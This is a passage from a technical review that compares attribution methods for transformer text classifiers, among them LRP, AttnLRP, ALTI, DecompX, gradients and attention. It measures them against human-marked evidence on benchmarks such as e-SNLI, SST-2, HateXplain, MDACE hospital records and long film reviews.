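where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and an $\epsilon$ of $10^{-6}$, only about a millionth of the total remains. Individual scores can still be large, but the positive and negative ones nearly cancel out.

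The other break is in the attention heads, where tokens affect both the attention weights and the vectors those weights multiply. Ali and colleagues fix both problems by treating the attention weights and standard deviations as constants during the backward pass, which takes only a few changes to the code. The prediction stays the same, and the method takes no more computation than Input×Gradient.

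The test starts with a text made entirely of unknown-word symbols and restores the real tokens in order of their attribution scores. A method does better the faster the probability of the correct label rises. On SST-2, Input×Gradient scored 0.847 and attention rollout 0.713. Holding the attention weights constant raised the Input×Gradient score to 0.855, holding the standard deviations in layer normalization constant raised it to 0.907, and doing both raised it to 0.908. On IMDB, holding only the attention weights constant lowered the score from 0.920 to 0.911, but doing both raised it to 0.939. Most of the improvement therefore came from the change to layer normalization.

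These scores were not yet equivalent to DecompX's. Arras and colleagues point out that early versions of LRP for transformers, including this one, used ordinary gradients for the activation functions.

Position is another possible source of error. *Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) argues that existing versions of LRP ignore the vectors that encode each token's position, so they break conservation and miss evidence that depends on structure. In BERT, the position vector is part of the embedding, so a score computed from the whole embedding combines the effects of the word and its position.

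### AttnLRP and credit for directing attention

*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) propagates relevance through the attention weights instead of holding them constant. When a head multiplies a weight by a value vector, AttnLRP gives half of the relevance to each. It then passes the weight's half back through the softmax to the raw score, and divides the raw score's relevance equally between the query and the key. A token can therefore get credit for directing attention, which isn't possible with ALTI, DecompX or earlier LRP.

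Relevance isn't conserved at the softmax. Even if all its inputs are zero, a softmax over $N$ positions outputs $1/N$ for each. Achtibat and colleagues treat this default output as a kind of bias, which absorbs some of the relevance.

In masking tests on Llama 2 with film reviews, AttnLRP scored 2.50, compared with 1.72 for LRP with constant attention weights, 1.23 for Integrated Gradients and 0.12 for Input×Gradient. This score is the area between the curve for masking the least relevant tokens first and the curve for masking the most relevant first, so it isn't comparable with AOPC.

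They also compared the scores with marked answers in SQuAD v2, a set of questions about short passages. For Mixtral, a model that sends each token to a few of its many feed-forward networks, AttnLRP's highest-scored token was in the answer 96% of the time, compared with 50% for LRP with constant weights. For Flan-T5, which has a more standard design, the figures were much closer, at 94% and 91%. The large gain on Mixtral may therefore come mainly from its unusual layers. Marked answers also differ from human rationales, because they show the correct answer rather than the words that justify it.

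One criticism of the equal split between factors is that it makes the scores depend on the order of multiplication. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of $x_1x_2x_3$ with inputs 2, 3 and 4 and output 24. If a network computes $x_1x_2$ first, the inputs get 6, 6 and 12. If it computes $x_2x_3$ first, they get 12, 6 and 6. The order doesn't affect the output, so it shouldn't affect the explanation. Setting any one input to zero lowers the output by 24 in either order.

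They also found that, for BERT on two sets of film reviews, scores computed with attention weights held constant matched the effect of removing one token at a time better than AttnLRP's scores did. The advantage came mostly from the middle and later layers. But removing one token at a time underrates redundant evidence, so it is a weak standard.

Both versions of LRP are now easy to run. Arras and colleagues show that AttnLRP, like earlier LRP, needs only small changes to the forward pass followed by ordinary Input×Gradient. On BERT, this implementation was almost twice as fast as the original AttnLRP software. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) presents a version of LRP that works on any type of model by following the graph of operations that software already builds to compute gradients.

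### The subject–verb benchmark

Arras and colleagues compared LRP, AttnLRP and ALTI-Logit with two gradient methods on about 28,500 Wikipedia sentences. The models had to choose between the singular and plural forms of a verb, such as "is" or "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". Each sentence had one to four misleading nouns between the subject and the verb that, like "cabinet", differed from the subject in number. BERT received the whole sentence with the verb masked, and the text-generating models received only the words before the verb.

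The researchers applied the attribution methods to the difference between the logits of the two verb forms, so a word that raised both equally got no credit. They checked whether the highest scores fell on the subject, which they identified with a parser. For BERT, the sentences had a median of 28 tokens, and the subject was a single token in 97% of them. The table gives the mean reciprocal rank of the subject.

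| Method | BERT base | BERT large | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | not tested | not tested | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| LRP, constant attention | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| AttnLRP | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Plain gradients | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
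| Random scores | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Letting relevance pass through the attention weights helped on BERT and Llama but hurt on GPT-2. No method was best for every type of model.

One of the other measures was unsuitable. It counted a token's score as correct if it was positive inside the subject, or zero or negative outside it. Random scores were correct half the time, while plain gradients were correct for only 4% of tokens on BERT. The length of a gradient is never negative, so nearly every token outside the subject counted as an error. LRP and AttnLRP also did worse than chance, because words outside the subject often got small positive scores.

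Plain gradients did surprisingly well on BERT base by the other measures, matching AttnLRP. The task may explain this, since changing the subject from singular to plural changes the correct verb, and plain gradients measure sensitivity to such changes. In a film review, an annotator wouldn't necessarily mark the words that would change the label most if replaced.

Arras and colleagues didn't test DecompX. But their LRP treats the same quantities as constants, so DecompX without biases would probably score close to LRP's 0.64 on BERT base, below plain gradients. A large lead in masking tests on sentiment may therefore not carry over to finding known evidence.

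## Which methods agree best with people on short texts?

No method comes first in every comparison. In the broadest early benchmark, Input×Gradient agreed best with people, but only when the researchers scored each token by the length of a vector. ALTI and DecompX have since done better on short reviews than attention and a summed form of Input×Gradient, but that comparison left out the stronger vector-length form.

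### The 2020 benchmark

*A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova et al., 2020) compared six attribution methods on three tasks. One was e-SNLI, with about 27 tokens per example. Another used the ERASER movie reviews, which BERT can read only up to 512 tokens. The third used tweets labeled positive, negative or neutral, with about 20 tokens each, half of them marked. For each task, the researchers trained five BERT classifiers that differed only in their random seeds. They then used each method to score the tokens for the correct label and computed mean average precision against the human marks.

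| Method | e-SNLI | Movie reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.297 | 0.079 | 0.573 |
| Input×Gradient (L2 norm) | 0.624 | 0.193 | 0.774 |
| Input×Gradient (mean) | 0.356 | 0.118 | 0.620 |
| Plain gradients (mean) | 0.614 | 0.187 | 0.725 |
| Occlusion | 0.537 | 0.091 | 0.710 |
| Shapley values (sampled) | 0.511 | 0.168 | 0.716 |
| LIME | 0.465 | 0.127 | 0.745 |

Input×Gradient did best on all three tasks with the L2 norm, but with the mean it was one of the worst methods. Cancellation between positive and negative values seems a likelier cause than the one Atanasova and colleagues suspect, which is that averaging so many values smooths out the differences between tokens. The mean ranks a text's tokens in the same order as the sum, because it divides every sum by the same number of dimensions. On e-SNLI, plain gradients also scored almost the same with the mean (0.614) as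 with the norm (0.615). The plain gradient method conventionally takes absolute values before averaging, so they can't cancel, while the positive and negative products in Input×Gradient can.

A method could also match human marks when the classifier has learned nothing, for instance by favoring long words. To test for this, Atanasova and colleagues also scored classifiers with random, untrained weights. On untrained BERT models, Input×Gradient with the norm fell to 0.254 on e-SNLI and 0.079 on the reviews, no better than random scores, so BERT's agreement with people came from training. On an LSTM, an older recurrent network, plain gradients scored 0.108 on the reviews after training and 0.106 before, so nearly all of their small advantage over random scores did not come from training.

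The perturbation methods needed much more computation but gained little from it. Sampling Shapley values on the reviews took about 4,500 times as many operations as computing gradients, and the resulting attributions agreed less well with the evidence people marked.

### ALTI and DecompX against human marks

The 2020 benchmark included no attention or decomposition methods. Ferreira and colleagues tested both kinds on a RoBERTa-based sentiment classifier trained on SST-2, using 15 training runs. For SST-2, they used an algorithm by Carton and colleagues to derive the marked evidence from people's sentiment ratings of individual phrases. They also prepared 50 short Yelp reviews, averaging 84 tokens, from outside the classifier's training data. A language model proposed the marks for these reviews after being given five hand-annotated examples, and the researchers corrected them.

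The table gives the area under the ROC curve, where chance is 50.

| Method | SST-2 | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| Final-layer attention | 35.6 | 51.9 |
| Attention rollout | 27.9 | 37.1 |
| Input×Gradient (absolute sum) | 50.7 | 51.5 |
| ALTI | 59.0 | 66.2 |
| DecompX with the classification head | 58.5 | 59.5 |
| DecompX without the head | 57.5 | 60.3 |

ALTI and DecompX clearly did better than the other methods on short texts. They also had higher average precision, which on Yelp was 48.4 for ALTI, 41.7 for DecompX with the head and 31.1 for Input×Gradient.

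The comparison with Input×Gradient is weaker than it looks, however. Ferreira and colleagues summed the products for each token and then took the absolute value, so positive and negative products could cancel. This is close to the mean version that did badly in 2020. They didn't test the norm version or plain gradients, the two that did well. Their comparison therefore shows only that the decomposition methods beat a poor form of Input×Gradient. Scoring the same 15 models with the L2 norm would show whether they also beat a good one, and would take little extra work.

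Ferreira and colleagues took absolute values of DecompX's signed scores, so a word that counted against the label ranked as high as one that counted equally for it. This may also have put DecompX at a disadvantage, and it may explain why the classification head added only one point on SST-2, even though removing it caused the largest drop in DecompX's own masking tests, which used the signs.

Even the best scores are modest. Rollout's 27.9 on SST-2 is so far below the chance score of 50 that reversing its ranking would give 72.1, well above ALTI, though nobody would propose reversed rollout as an explanation. Rollout probably gives high scores to punctuation and function words. If so, a ranking that only put those tokens last would score far above 50. Ranking words by rarity would therefore be a more demanding baseline than random scores.

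DecompX's advantage in masking tests evidently doesn't guarantee closer agreement with people. It had a large lead over ALTI in the original masking tests on SST-2, but the two agree equally well with human marks on SST-2, and ALTI agrees better on Yelp. The masking and human-mark comparisons used different models, but Ferreira and colleagues also ran masking tests on their own classifier, where both methods were among the most faithful.

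The evidence for GlobEnc and relevance propagation comes mainly from masking tests. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024) applied relevance propagation and Input×Gradient to four language models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Relevance propagation was more accurate than Input×Gradient at identifying the tokens that affected the prediction. However, the highest scores often went to structural tokens, such as the marker that opens the input. On news articles about forced labor, the methods also gave high scores to bylines and the names of news agencies.

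Brandl and Eberle then examined the 5% of tokens with the greatest effect in each kind of explanation. Common function words made up 12–25% of these tokens for the attribution methods and 34–39% for the human rationales. People tend to mark whole phrases, including words like "the" and "of", so a method that finds only the informative words will miss part of what they marked. The markers are easier to handle because researchers can remove them before comparing scores with human marks.

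### Gradients and attention in larger language models

In *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024) tested three methods on language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They used 300 test examples each from e-SNLI and FEVER, and 100 short biographies in which the model had to identify a medical occupation. For each text, they selected as many words as the annotators had marked, then computed F1. The table gives the scores after ten epochs of training on the labels.

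| Model and method | e-SNLI | FEVER | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 26.5 | 33.9 | 22.0 |
| Mistral: attention | 42.1 | 38.6 | 38.3 |
| Mistral: plain gradients | 49.7 | 40.4 | 46.9 |
| Mistral: Input×Gradient | 42.7 | 39.2 | 45.4 |
| Llama 2: attention | 32.9 | 32.9 | 32.3 |
| Llama 2: plain gradients | 46.6 | 38.5 | 34.1 |
| Llama 2: Input×Gradient | 46.4 | 38.1 | 35.4 |
| Llama 3: attention | 28.6 | 34.8 | 29.6 |
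| Llama 3: plain gradients | 44.6 | 35.6 | 41.7 |
| Llama 3: Input×Gradient | 49.2 | 36.3 | 46.7 |

Changing only the base model can reverse the ranking of methods. Plain gradients did better than Input×Gradient on all three datasets for Mistral, and worse on all three for Llama 3. On e-SNLI, the difference was 7.0 points in one direction and 4.6 in the other, with the same texts, marks and measure. The best method for one classifier may therefore not be the best for another, even on the same task.

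The best result on FEVER is only 6.5 points above random, compared with 23.2 points on e-SNLI. This is probably partly because FEVER annotators marked whole sentences. If a marked sentence has 20 words and the classifier depends on five of them, the method still has to select 20 words, and the other 15 can come from anywhere in the text.

Training on the task generally improved agreement. Before training, the models were barely better than chance at classifying e-SNLI and FEVER examples. Training raised Llama 2's Input×Gradient score from 35.4 to 46.4 on e-SNLI, and from 31.0, which was below random, to 38.1 on FEVER. Over the ten epochs, the correlation between accuracy and agreement on FEVER ranged from 0.70 to 0.97 across the three models. Accuracy and agreement both tend to rise during training, so this correlation can't show that one causes the other. On the biographies, which the models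 could already classify well, Llama 2's score fell by 2.5 points.

Attributions for a more accurate classifier don't always match human-marked evidence better. In the 2020 benchmark, a simple convolutional network classified tweets less accurately than BERT, with an F1 of 0.730 compared with 0.781. But plain gradients on the convolutional network had a mean average precision of 0.816, higher than the 0.774 of Input×Gradient on BERT.

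### When the evidence lies in a pair of texts

In e-SNLI and FEVER, the evidence is often a relation between two texts. One e-SNLI example pairs a premise in which an adult "holds a stick" with a hypothesis in which an adult is "empty-handed". Neither phrase alone contradicts anything, so a list of separate token scores can't express the reason for the label.

Sun and colleagues therefore compared three types of explanation. Token explanations score single tokens. Token-pair explanations score every combination of a token from one text with a token from the other. Span-pair explanations use an algorithm that groups strongly linked tokens into spans, then gives each pair of spans the average score of its token pairs. They derived each type from attention, Shapley values and gradients, using BERT and BART on SNLI and FEVER. To keep the comparison fair, they adjusted the cutoffs so that each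 type selected the same number of tokens.

Token pairs and span pairs both agreed better with human marks than token explanations. Longer selections can't fully explain this, because token pairs contain no spans. Kamp and colleagues had also found that counting whole phrases left agreement with annotators about the same. The improvement may come from linking the two texts. The marks may also explain part of it, because Sun and colleagues compared pair explanations with marks that annotators had made as pairs, while the single-token marks on SNLI came from a separate annotation project.

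Among the underlying methods, Integrated Gradients agreed best with people on FEVER and tied with attention for first place on SNLI. But token explanations often scored below the random baseline, whereas several methods had scored about twice the random baseline on e-SNLI in 2020. Different baselines may explain part of this gap. Atanasova and colleagues gave every token a random score, while Sun and colleagues randomly selected only enough tokens to match the average number of span explanations.

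Span pairs agreed well with people, but they were never the most comprehensive type of explanation in the 12 combinations of dataset, model and method. Token explanations were the most comprehensive in seven. A span includes neighboring words that make it readable. Annotators tend to mark these words, but masking them has little effect on the prediction.

### Hate speech and demographic groups

Talukdar and colleagues scored Integrated Gradients and SHAP (a method based on Shapley values) on HateXplain, and Integrated Gradients agreed better with the human marks on three models. On BERT, the AUPRC was 0.52 for Integrated Gradients and 0.43 for SHAP. On RoBERTa, the scores were 0.56 and 0.48. The third model had trained partly on the human marks. For a typical post, a random ranking has an expected average precision of about 0.33. The researchers also computed separate results for posts about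 eight demographic groups, since an average score can hide differences between kinds of text.

BERT with Integrated Gradients scored 0.58 for posts about women and 0.47 for posts about refugees. Talukdar and colleagues report that the largest gap between groups was 0.08, but these two scores differ by 0.11. RoBERTa's group scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.61.

The attribution method affects which groups score highest and lowest. With SHAP on BERT, posts about Arabs scored highest (0.45) and posts about Jewish people scored lowest (0.37). Differences between groups were statistically significant with Integrated Gradients (p < 0.00001) but not with SHAP (p = 0.10). Some groups, including refugees, had relatively few posts, which makes their averages less certain.

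The share of marked words may differ between groups, which would also change the random baseline, so these gaps alone don't show that the methods explain some groups' posts worse. Subtracting a separate baseline for each group would remove this effect. Whatever the cause, a content moderator would find the highlights less helpful for some groups.

### Density, signs and negation

In the 2020 results, Input×Gradient with the norm seems to do better on tweets (0.774) than on e-SNLI (0.624), but the random baseline is also much higher on tweets. One correction is to calculate how much of the distance from random to perfect a method covers:

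$$\frac{\text{score}-\text{random}}{1-\text{random}}$$

For Input×Gradient, this gives 0.47 on both e-SNLI and tweets, and 0.12 on the movie reviews. For LIME, it gives 0.24 on e-SNLI, 0.40 on tweets and 0.05 on the reviews. LIME therefore really is weaker on e-SNLI than on tweets, while the apparent difference between the two datasets for Input×Gradient comes entirely from density.

Dense marks also make it harder to tell methods apart, because even random scores do well and the remaining range is narrow. Brandl and Eberle use Cohen's kappa instead of F1 because it corrects for chance agreement. Their annotators reached a kappa of only 0.36 with each other when marking evidence for and against claims about climate change, so no method can agree closely with all of them on that task.

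The handling of negative scores matters most for negation. Suppose a classifier labels "The film is not funny" negative and the annotator marks "not funny". A signed method might give "not" a score of 1.5, "film" 0.1 and "funny" −0.8, because "funny" alone suggests a positive review. Setting negative scores to zero, as Talukdar and colleagues do, ranks "funny" below "film". Taking absolute values, as Ferreira and colleagues do, ranks the two marked words highest.

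For mixed reviews, setting negative scores to zero works better than taking absolute values. If "Great cast, dull story" is labeled negative, setting negative scores to zero correctly removes "great", while taking absolute values keeps it. The better rule therefore depends on how many negated phrases and mixed opinions a dataset contains. ALTI's scores are unsigned, so they also work better for negation than for mixed opinions.

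### How large the gaps are beside training variation

Repeated training runs show which differences between methods would hold for another classifier trained the same way. The table compares some of these differences with the standard deviation of each method's score across runs. All scores are on a scale from 0 to 1. The first four rows use mean average precision over five runs of BERT, and the last three use the area under the ROC curve over 15 runs of the RoBERTa-based model.

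| Comparison | Dataset | Gap | Standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input×Gradient: norm over mean | e-SNLI | 0.268 | 0.004 and 0.005 |
| Input×Gradient (norm) over LIME | e-SNLI | 0.159 | 0.004 and 0.008 |
| Input×Gradient over plain gradients (both norm) | e-SNLI | 0.009 | 0.004 and 0.003 |
| Input×Gradient over plain gradients (both norm) | Movie reviews | 0.005 | 0.005 and 0.006 |
| ALTI over Input×Gradient (absolute sum) | SST-2 | 0.083 | 0.028 and 0.015 |
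| ALTI over DecompX with the head | SST-2 | 0.005 | 0.028 and 0.016 |
| ALTI over DecompX with the head | Yelp | 0.067 | 0.021 and 0.020 |

Choosing between norm and mean made a larger difference than choosing between Input×Gradient and LIME. When both gradient methods use the norm, they differ on the movie reviews by no more than the variation between training runs. The difference between ALTI and DecompX on SST-2 is also no larger than the variation between runs. ALTI's lead on Yelp is large compared with this variation, but it is based on only 50 reviews. Another 50 might give a different result, and the variation between runs doesn't measure that uncertainty.

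The 0.159 advantage of gradient methods over perturbation methods does not hold in every setting. When Kamp and colleagues selected only a few tokens per text on e-SNLI, perturbation methods agreed better with people than gradient methods did.

Attention is the least predictable method. In tests of fine-tuned models by Fayyaz and colleagues, it scored lowest in all nine combinations of model and dataset, and below chance on SST-2. On HateXplain, however, Mathew and colleagues obtained an AUPRC of 0.778 from BERT's attention weights, while Talukdar and colleagues obtained 0.52 from Integrated Gradients with the same type of model. The two teams trained separate classifiers and processed the scores differently, so the gap can't be attributed to the methods alone.

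## How well do the methods find evidence in long documents?

On hospital records of up to 6,000 tokens, the best attribution methods recover a useful share of the evidence that professional coders marked. Results on other documents are worse. On film reviews, the attention weights of a transformer built for long texts matched human marks no better than random scores, and a legal expert rejected most of the highlights that two methods produced from human rights cases. No published comparison appears to test ALTI or DecompX against human marks on documents this long.

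### The comparison on hospital records

Edin and colleagues trained a classifier to assign billing codes to discharge summaries and compared its attributions with the coders' marks in MDACE. The classifier has 131 million parameters. Its encoder, a version of RoBERTa pre-trained on medical articles and clinical notes, turns the record into one vector $h_i$ per token. A final attention layer has a learned vector $c_j$ for each code $j$ and computes

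$$a_{ji}=\text{softmax}_i\big(c_j\cdot h_iW_K\big),\qquad p_j=\text{sigmoid}\Big(\text{LN}\Big(\sum_i a_{ji}\,h_iW_V\Big)W_{out}\Big)$$

where $p_j$ is the probability of the code. This layer has a single head and no residual connection, so everything the classifier knows about the record reaches the output through the weights $a_{ji}$. In BERT, by contrast, the CLS vector has already collected information in earlier layers and carries it past the final attention block. The coding model therefore gives attention weights an unusually good chance of being informative.

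The researchers trained the classifier ten times, with different random seeds, on about 48,000 summaries that had codes but no marked evidence. They set each method's threshold on 60 marked records and tested it on another 61, which had about 14 codes each. For comparison, they trained a supervised model to match its final attention weights to the coders' marks in 181 records. The table gives averages over the ten runs, in percent. "Spans found" is span recall, and "no highlight" is the empty rate.

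| Method | F1 | Standard deviation of F1 | AUPRC | Spans found | No highlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 64.7 |
| Attention rollout | 3.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 25.1 | 0.0 |
| DeepLIFT | 31.2 | 1.5 | 24.1 | 45.1 | 9.1 |
| Input×Gradient | 31.6 | 1.2 | 24.8 | 46.4 | 9.5 |
| Integrated Gradients | 31.9 | 3.2 | 26.0 | 49.4 | 5.2 |
| Attention × its gradient | 34.8 | 5.0 | 29.0 | 51.8 | 16.0 |
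| Attention | 36.6 | 5.3 | 31.4 | 53.2 | 21.1 |
| AttInGrad | 41.5 | 3.2 | 37.1 | 59.3 | 3.0 |
| Supervised model: attention | 42.2 | 3.7 | 37.3 | 60.5 | 13.5 |
| Supervised model: AttInGrad | 43.0 | 1.9 | 38.8 | 63.9 | 1.2 |

The three gradient methods differ by less than a point, no more than the variation between training runs. Attention has a higher F1 than all three but leaves a fifth of the codes without a highlight. The same threshold applies to every code, so a code whose weight is spread thinly over the record may have no token that reaches the threshold.

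With AttInGrad, which multiplies attention by Input×Gradient, the coder would see at least part of 59% of the evidence spans. Coders had marked about a third of the five top-scored tokens for each code as evidence. A perfect ranking couldn't raise that share to 100%, because the coders often marked fewer than five tokens for a code. They also left many repeated mentions of a diagnosis unmarked, so some of the apparent errors are probably good evidence.

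Length alone doesn't seem to make evidence hard to find. With the correction for chance used earlier for short texts, Input×Gradient covers about 0.25 of the distance from random to perfect on these records, compared with 0.12 on film reviews cut at 512 tokens and 0.47 on e-SNLI. The comparison is rough because the models differ and the measures aren't quite the same. The type of evidence may matter more than length. Evidence for a medical code is often the name of the disease, which appears in similar words in many training records, while reviewers can praise a film in many different ways.

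Perturbation methods were so slow on these records that Edin and colleagues ran them on only one of the ten trained models. On that model, LIME did fairly well, with an F1 of 36.1, compared with 38.3 for attention and 39.9 for AttInGrad. Masking single tokens gave an F1 of 32.9. LIME also found part of 58.4% of the evidence spans, more than any other method (AttInGrad found part of 55.3%). With only one model, differences of a few points could easily be due to chance.

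A test set of 61 records is small, so the researchers also trained ten models without any MDACE records and tested them on 242. The results hardly changed, with F1 at 41.5 for AttInGrad, 36.4 for attention and 32.0 for Input×Gradient. The standard deviations were smaller, at 1.6, 2.7 and 0.8. AttInGrad's lead is therefore well established for this type of model, although all the records come from one hospital.

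### Why attention rollout collapsed

Rollout had an F1 of 3.1, compared with 36.6 for final-layer attention, although it might be expected to do better because it traces the weights back through the encoder. Its precision was only 1.7% and its recall 24.1%, so it highlighted a large amount of text, little of which was evidence.

Rollout's fixed assumption that half of each vector comes from the residual connection probably explains much of this. Under that assumption, only $(1/2)^{12}$, or 0.02%, of a vector stays at its own position throughout a twelve-layer encoder. Attention spreads nearly all the rest over other tokens, though some of it returns to the original position. The true amount of mixing is much smaller. Kobayashi and colleagues measured an average of 16% per layer in RoBERTa. At that rate, about 12% would stay in place through twelve layers, about 500 times as much as under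 rollout's assumption. Rollout's failure is therefore weak evidence against tracing information through the layers with a better estimate of the mixing.

Masking tests show that rollout's scores carry some information. Removing up to 100 of its top-scored tokens gave a comprehensiveness of 0.39, compared with 0.03 for random scores and 0.82 for attention. Rollout apparently finds the right area of the record often enough for the removal to affect the prediction, but it isn't precise enough to pick out two or three marked tokens.

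### How AttInGrad combines two weak methods

Edin and colleagues noticed that attention and Input×Gradient often disagreed about the most important tokens, but that their errors seldom overlapped. AttInGrad multiplies the two scores:

$$s_{ji}=a_{ji}\cdot\left\lVert x_i\odot\frac{\partial f_j}{\partial x_i}\right\rVert_2$$

Here $x_i$ is the token's embedding, $f_j$ is the output for code $j$, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. A token needs a reasonably high score from both methods to rank near the top. The scores below are invented, and are for the hypertension code.

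| Token | Attention | Input×Gradient | AttInGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| hypertension | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.120 |
| the comma after it | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.020 |
| diabetes | 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.007 |

Attention alone would rank the comma first, and Input×Gradient alone would rank "diabetes" first. Their product ranks "hypertension" first.

Attention often favored punctuation and formatting marks, such as commas. These made up 32.2% of the tokens in the test records but only 5.8% of those in the marked evidence. F1 for both attention and AttInGrad was lower in training runs that had more of these tokens among their top five. Comprehensiveness was lower too, so the highlighted punctuation marks were also not the tokens whose removal most affected the classifier.

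To test whether AttInGrad does more than lower the scores of punctuation tokens, Edin and colleagues set those scores to zero for each method. Attention's F1 rose from 36.5 to 40.2, AttInGrad's rose from 41.5 to 42.4, and Input×Gradient's hardly changed. Because AttInGrad was still ahead, they conclude that other factors contribute to its advantage. But its lead over attention shrank from 5.0 points to 2.2, with standard deviations of 3.9 and 2.4 across runs. The evidence for an additional benefit is therefore much weaker than the evidence that punctuation was the main problem. Removing punctuation from the attention scores takes almost no computation and achieves about three-quarters of unfiltered AttInGrad's gain over unfiltered attention.

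Multiplying the scores can't correct every error. Suppose the model from another training run stores most of the information about "hypertension" at the comma, so that attention gives the comma 0.59 and the word only 0.01. The products are about 0.030 for the comma and 0.006 for "hypertension", so the comma ranks first. AttInGrad can lower the comma's score, but it can't transfer that score to the word the information came from. This may be why AttInGrad still varies more between training runs than Input×Gradient does.

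Attention's F1 runs from about 31 to 42 within one standard deviation of its average, so anyone who trains only one model could find it no better than gradients or as good as attention trained on human marks, even with the same records. Input×Gradient has a lower average but varies much less, and the same range for it is about 30 to 33.

On the faithfulness tests, AttInGrad had the highest comprehensiveness (0.86, against 0.75 for Input×Gradient), but Input×Gradient had better sufficiency (0.17, against 0.22 for AttInGrad, where lower is better). Attention had worse sufficiency than either, at 0.29. The attention-based methods seem to rank important tokens at the top but miss other tokens that the classifier needs.

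### When the classifier misses the code

The averages above include both codes the classifier predicted and codes it missed. When Edin and colleagues scored the two groups separately, agreement with the coders was much lower for the missed codes.

| Method | F1, predicted codes | F1, missed codes | No highlight, predicted codes | No highlight, missed codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 39.6 | 27.7 | 9.1 | 47.2 |
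| Input×Gradient | 33.4 | 27.2 | 4.6 | 20.0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 33.7 | 27.8 | 1.3 | 13.6 |
| AttInGrad | 43.9 | 35.7 | 0.2 | 8.9 |

For attention, all of the drop came from recall, which fell from 45.8% to 21.4%, while precision rose from 35.1% to 40.1%. When the classifier missed a code, often no token's attention weight reached the threshold, but the few tokens that did reach it were at least as likely to be marked. Attention also ranked tokens less accurately. The share of marked tokens in its top five, which doesn't depend on a threshold, fell from 44.5% to 31.9%.

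Even so, AttInGrad's F1 for missed codes is higher than Input×Gradient's for predicted ones. The classifier often responds to the right passage, but not strongly enough to assign the code. Highlights for codes just below the cutoff might therefore help a coder find missed codes.

In normal use, a coder would see highlights only for the codes the classifier suggests, so the figures for predicted codes are the relevant ones. However, they include only correct suggestions. A wrong suggestion has no marked evidence to compare its highlight with, so these experiments can't show whether the highlight would help the coder notice the mistake or make the wrong code look convincing.

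### Changing the classifier's training

Training on marked evidence raised attention's F1 from 36.6 to 42.2 but hardly affected the gradient methods. Input×Gradient rose from 31.6 to 32.0 and Integrated Gradients from 31.9 to 32.2. The classifier's F1 for predicting the codes was also about the same, at 67.5 with the marks and 67.7 without.

Edin and colleagues suspect that training on the marks mainly corrected the attention weights by making the encoder keep information at the positions it came from. If the marks had taught the classifier to use better evidence, agreement should have improved for every method, but it did not. AttInGrad's results fit this explanation, since it improved on attention by 4.9 points in the ordinary model but by only 0.8 in the supervised one. AttInGrad on a model trained without marked records does nearly as well as attention on a model trained with 181 of them.

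The researchers also tried three ways of making the classifier depend on fewer irrelevant tokens, none of which needs human marks:

- **Gradient penalty.** The training loss includes the length of the gradient with respect to the embeddings, which discourages the classifier from responding to small changes in many tokens.
- **Adversarial noise.** The classifier trains on embeddings with small changes chosen to cause as much error as possible.
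- **Token masking.** A copy of the trained classifier learns to give the same output with about 90% of the input masked.

Input×Gradient's F1 rose from 31.6 to 33.0 with the gradient penalty and to 33.1 with token masking. AttInGrad's F1 barely changed, going from 41.5 to 41.2 with the gradient penalty and 41.9 with token masking, but adversarial noise lowered it to 39.3. The researchers recommend combining token masking with AttInGrad, though nearly all of the combination's advantage over ordinary attention comes from AttInGrad. They couldn't establish whether the new training methods made the classifier use fewer irrelevant tokens, because that would require an attribution method already known to be correct.

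### Film reviews and a transformer built for long texts

BERT compares every token with every other, which takes a lot of computation on long texts, so it accepts at most 512 tokens. Longformer accepts several thousand because most of its tokens attend only to their neighbours, while a few, including CLS, attend to the whole text. Bujel, Caines and colleagues tested whether Longformer's attention weights pick out the evidence in film reviews (*Finding the Needle in a Haystack*, 2023). The reviews averaged 686 words, nearly three-quarters were longer than 512 words, and people had marked about 8% of the text as evidence.

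The simplest method took the CLS weights in the final layer and selected the highest-scored tokens. The researchers compared it with models in which the token scores are part of the classifier. In these models, a small network gives each token's vector $t_i$ a score $s_i$ between 0 and 1, and the classifier uses the weighted average

$$c=\frac{\sum_i s_i^{\beta}\,t_i}{\sum_i s_i^{\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ controls how strongly the average favors high-scored tokens.

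The models differ in how they learn the scores. An older version pushes the highest score in each text towards the text's label (1 or 0) and the lowest towards 0. The researchers' ranked version pushes the top $k$% of scores towards the label and the rest towards 0. None of the models has access to which words people marked, although $k$ is based on how much text people marked. The last model uses the same ranked training but runs RoBERTa on each sentence separately, so it combines sentences only in the final average.

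The table gives averages over three training runs, in percent. "Positive" and "negative" refer to the evidence that each model had to find.

| Model | F1, positive | Average precision, positive | F1, negative | Average precision, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 5.5 | 8.5 | 6.0 | 9.9 |
| Longformer: attention weights | 5.9 | 7.9 | 5.7 | 9.0 |
| Longformer: only highest and lowest scores trained | 6.9 | 7.8 | 8.3 | 10.6 |
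| Longformer: all scores trained | 14.1 | 12.0 | 19.6 | 16.4 |
| Sentence by sentence: all scores trained | 25.5 | 26.8 | 27.3 | 29.8 |

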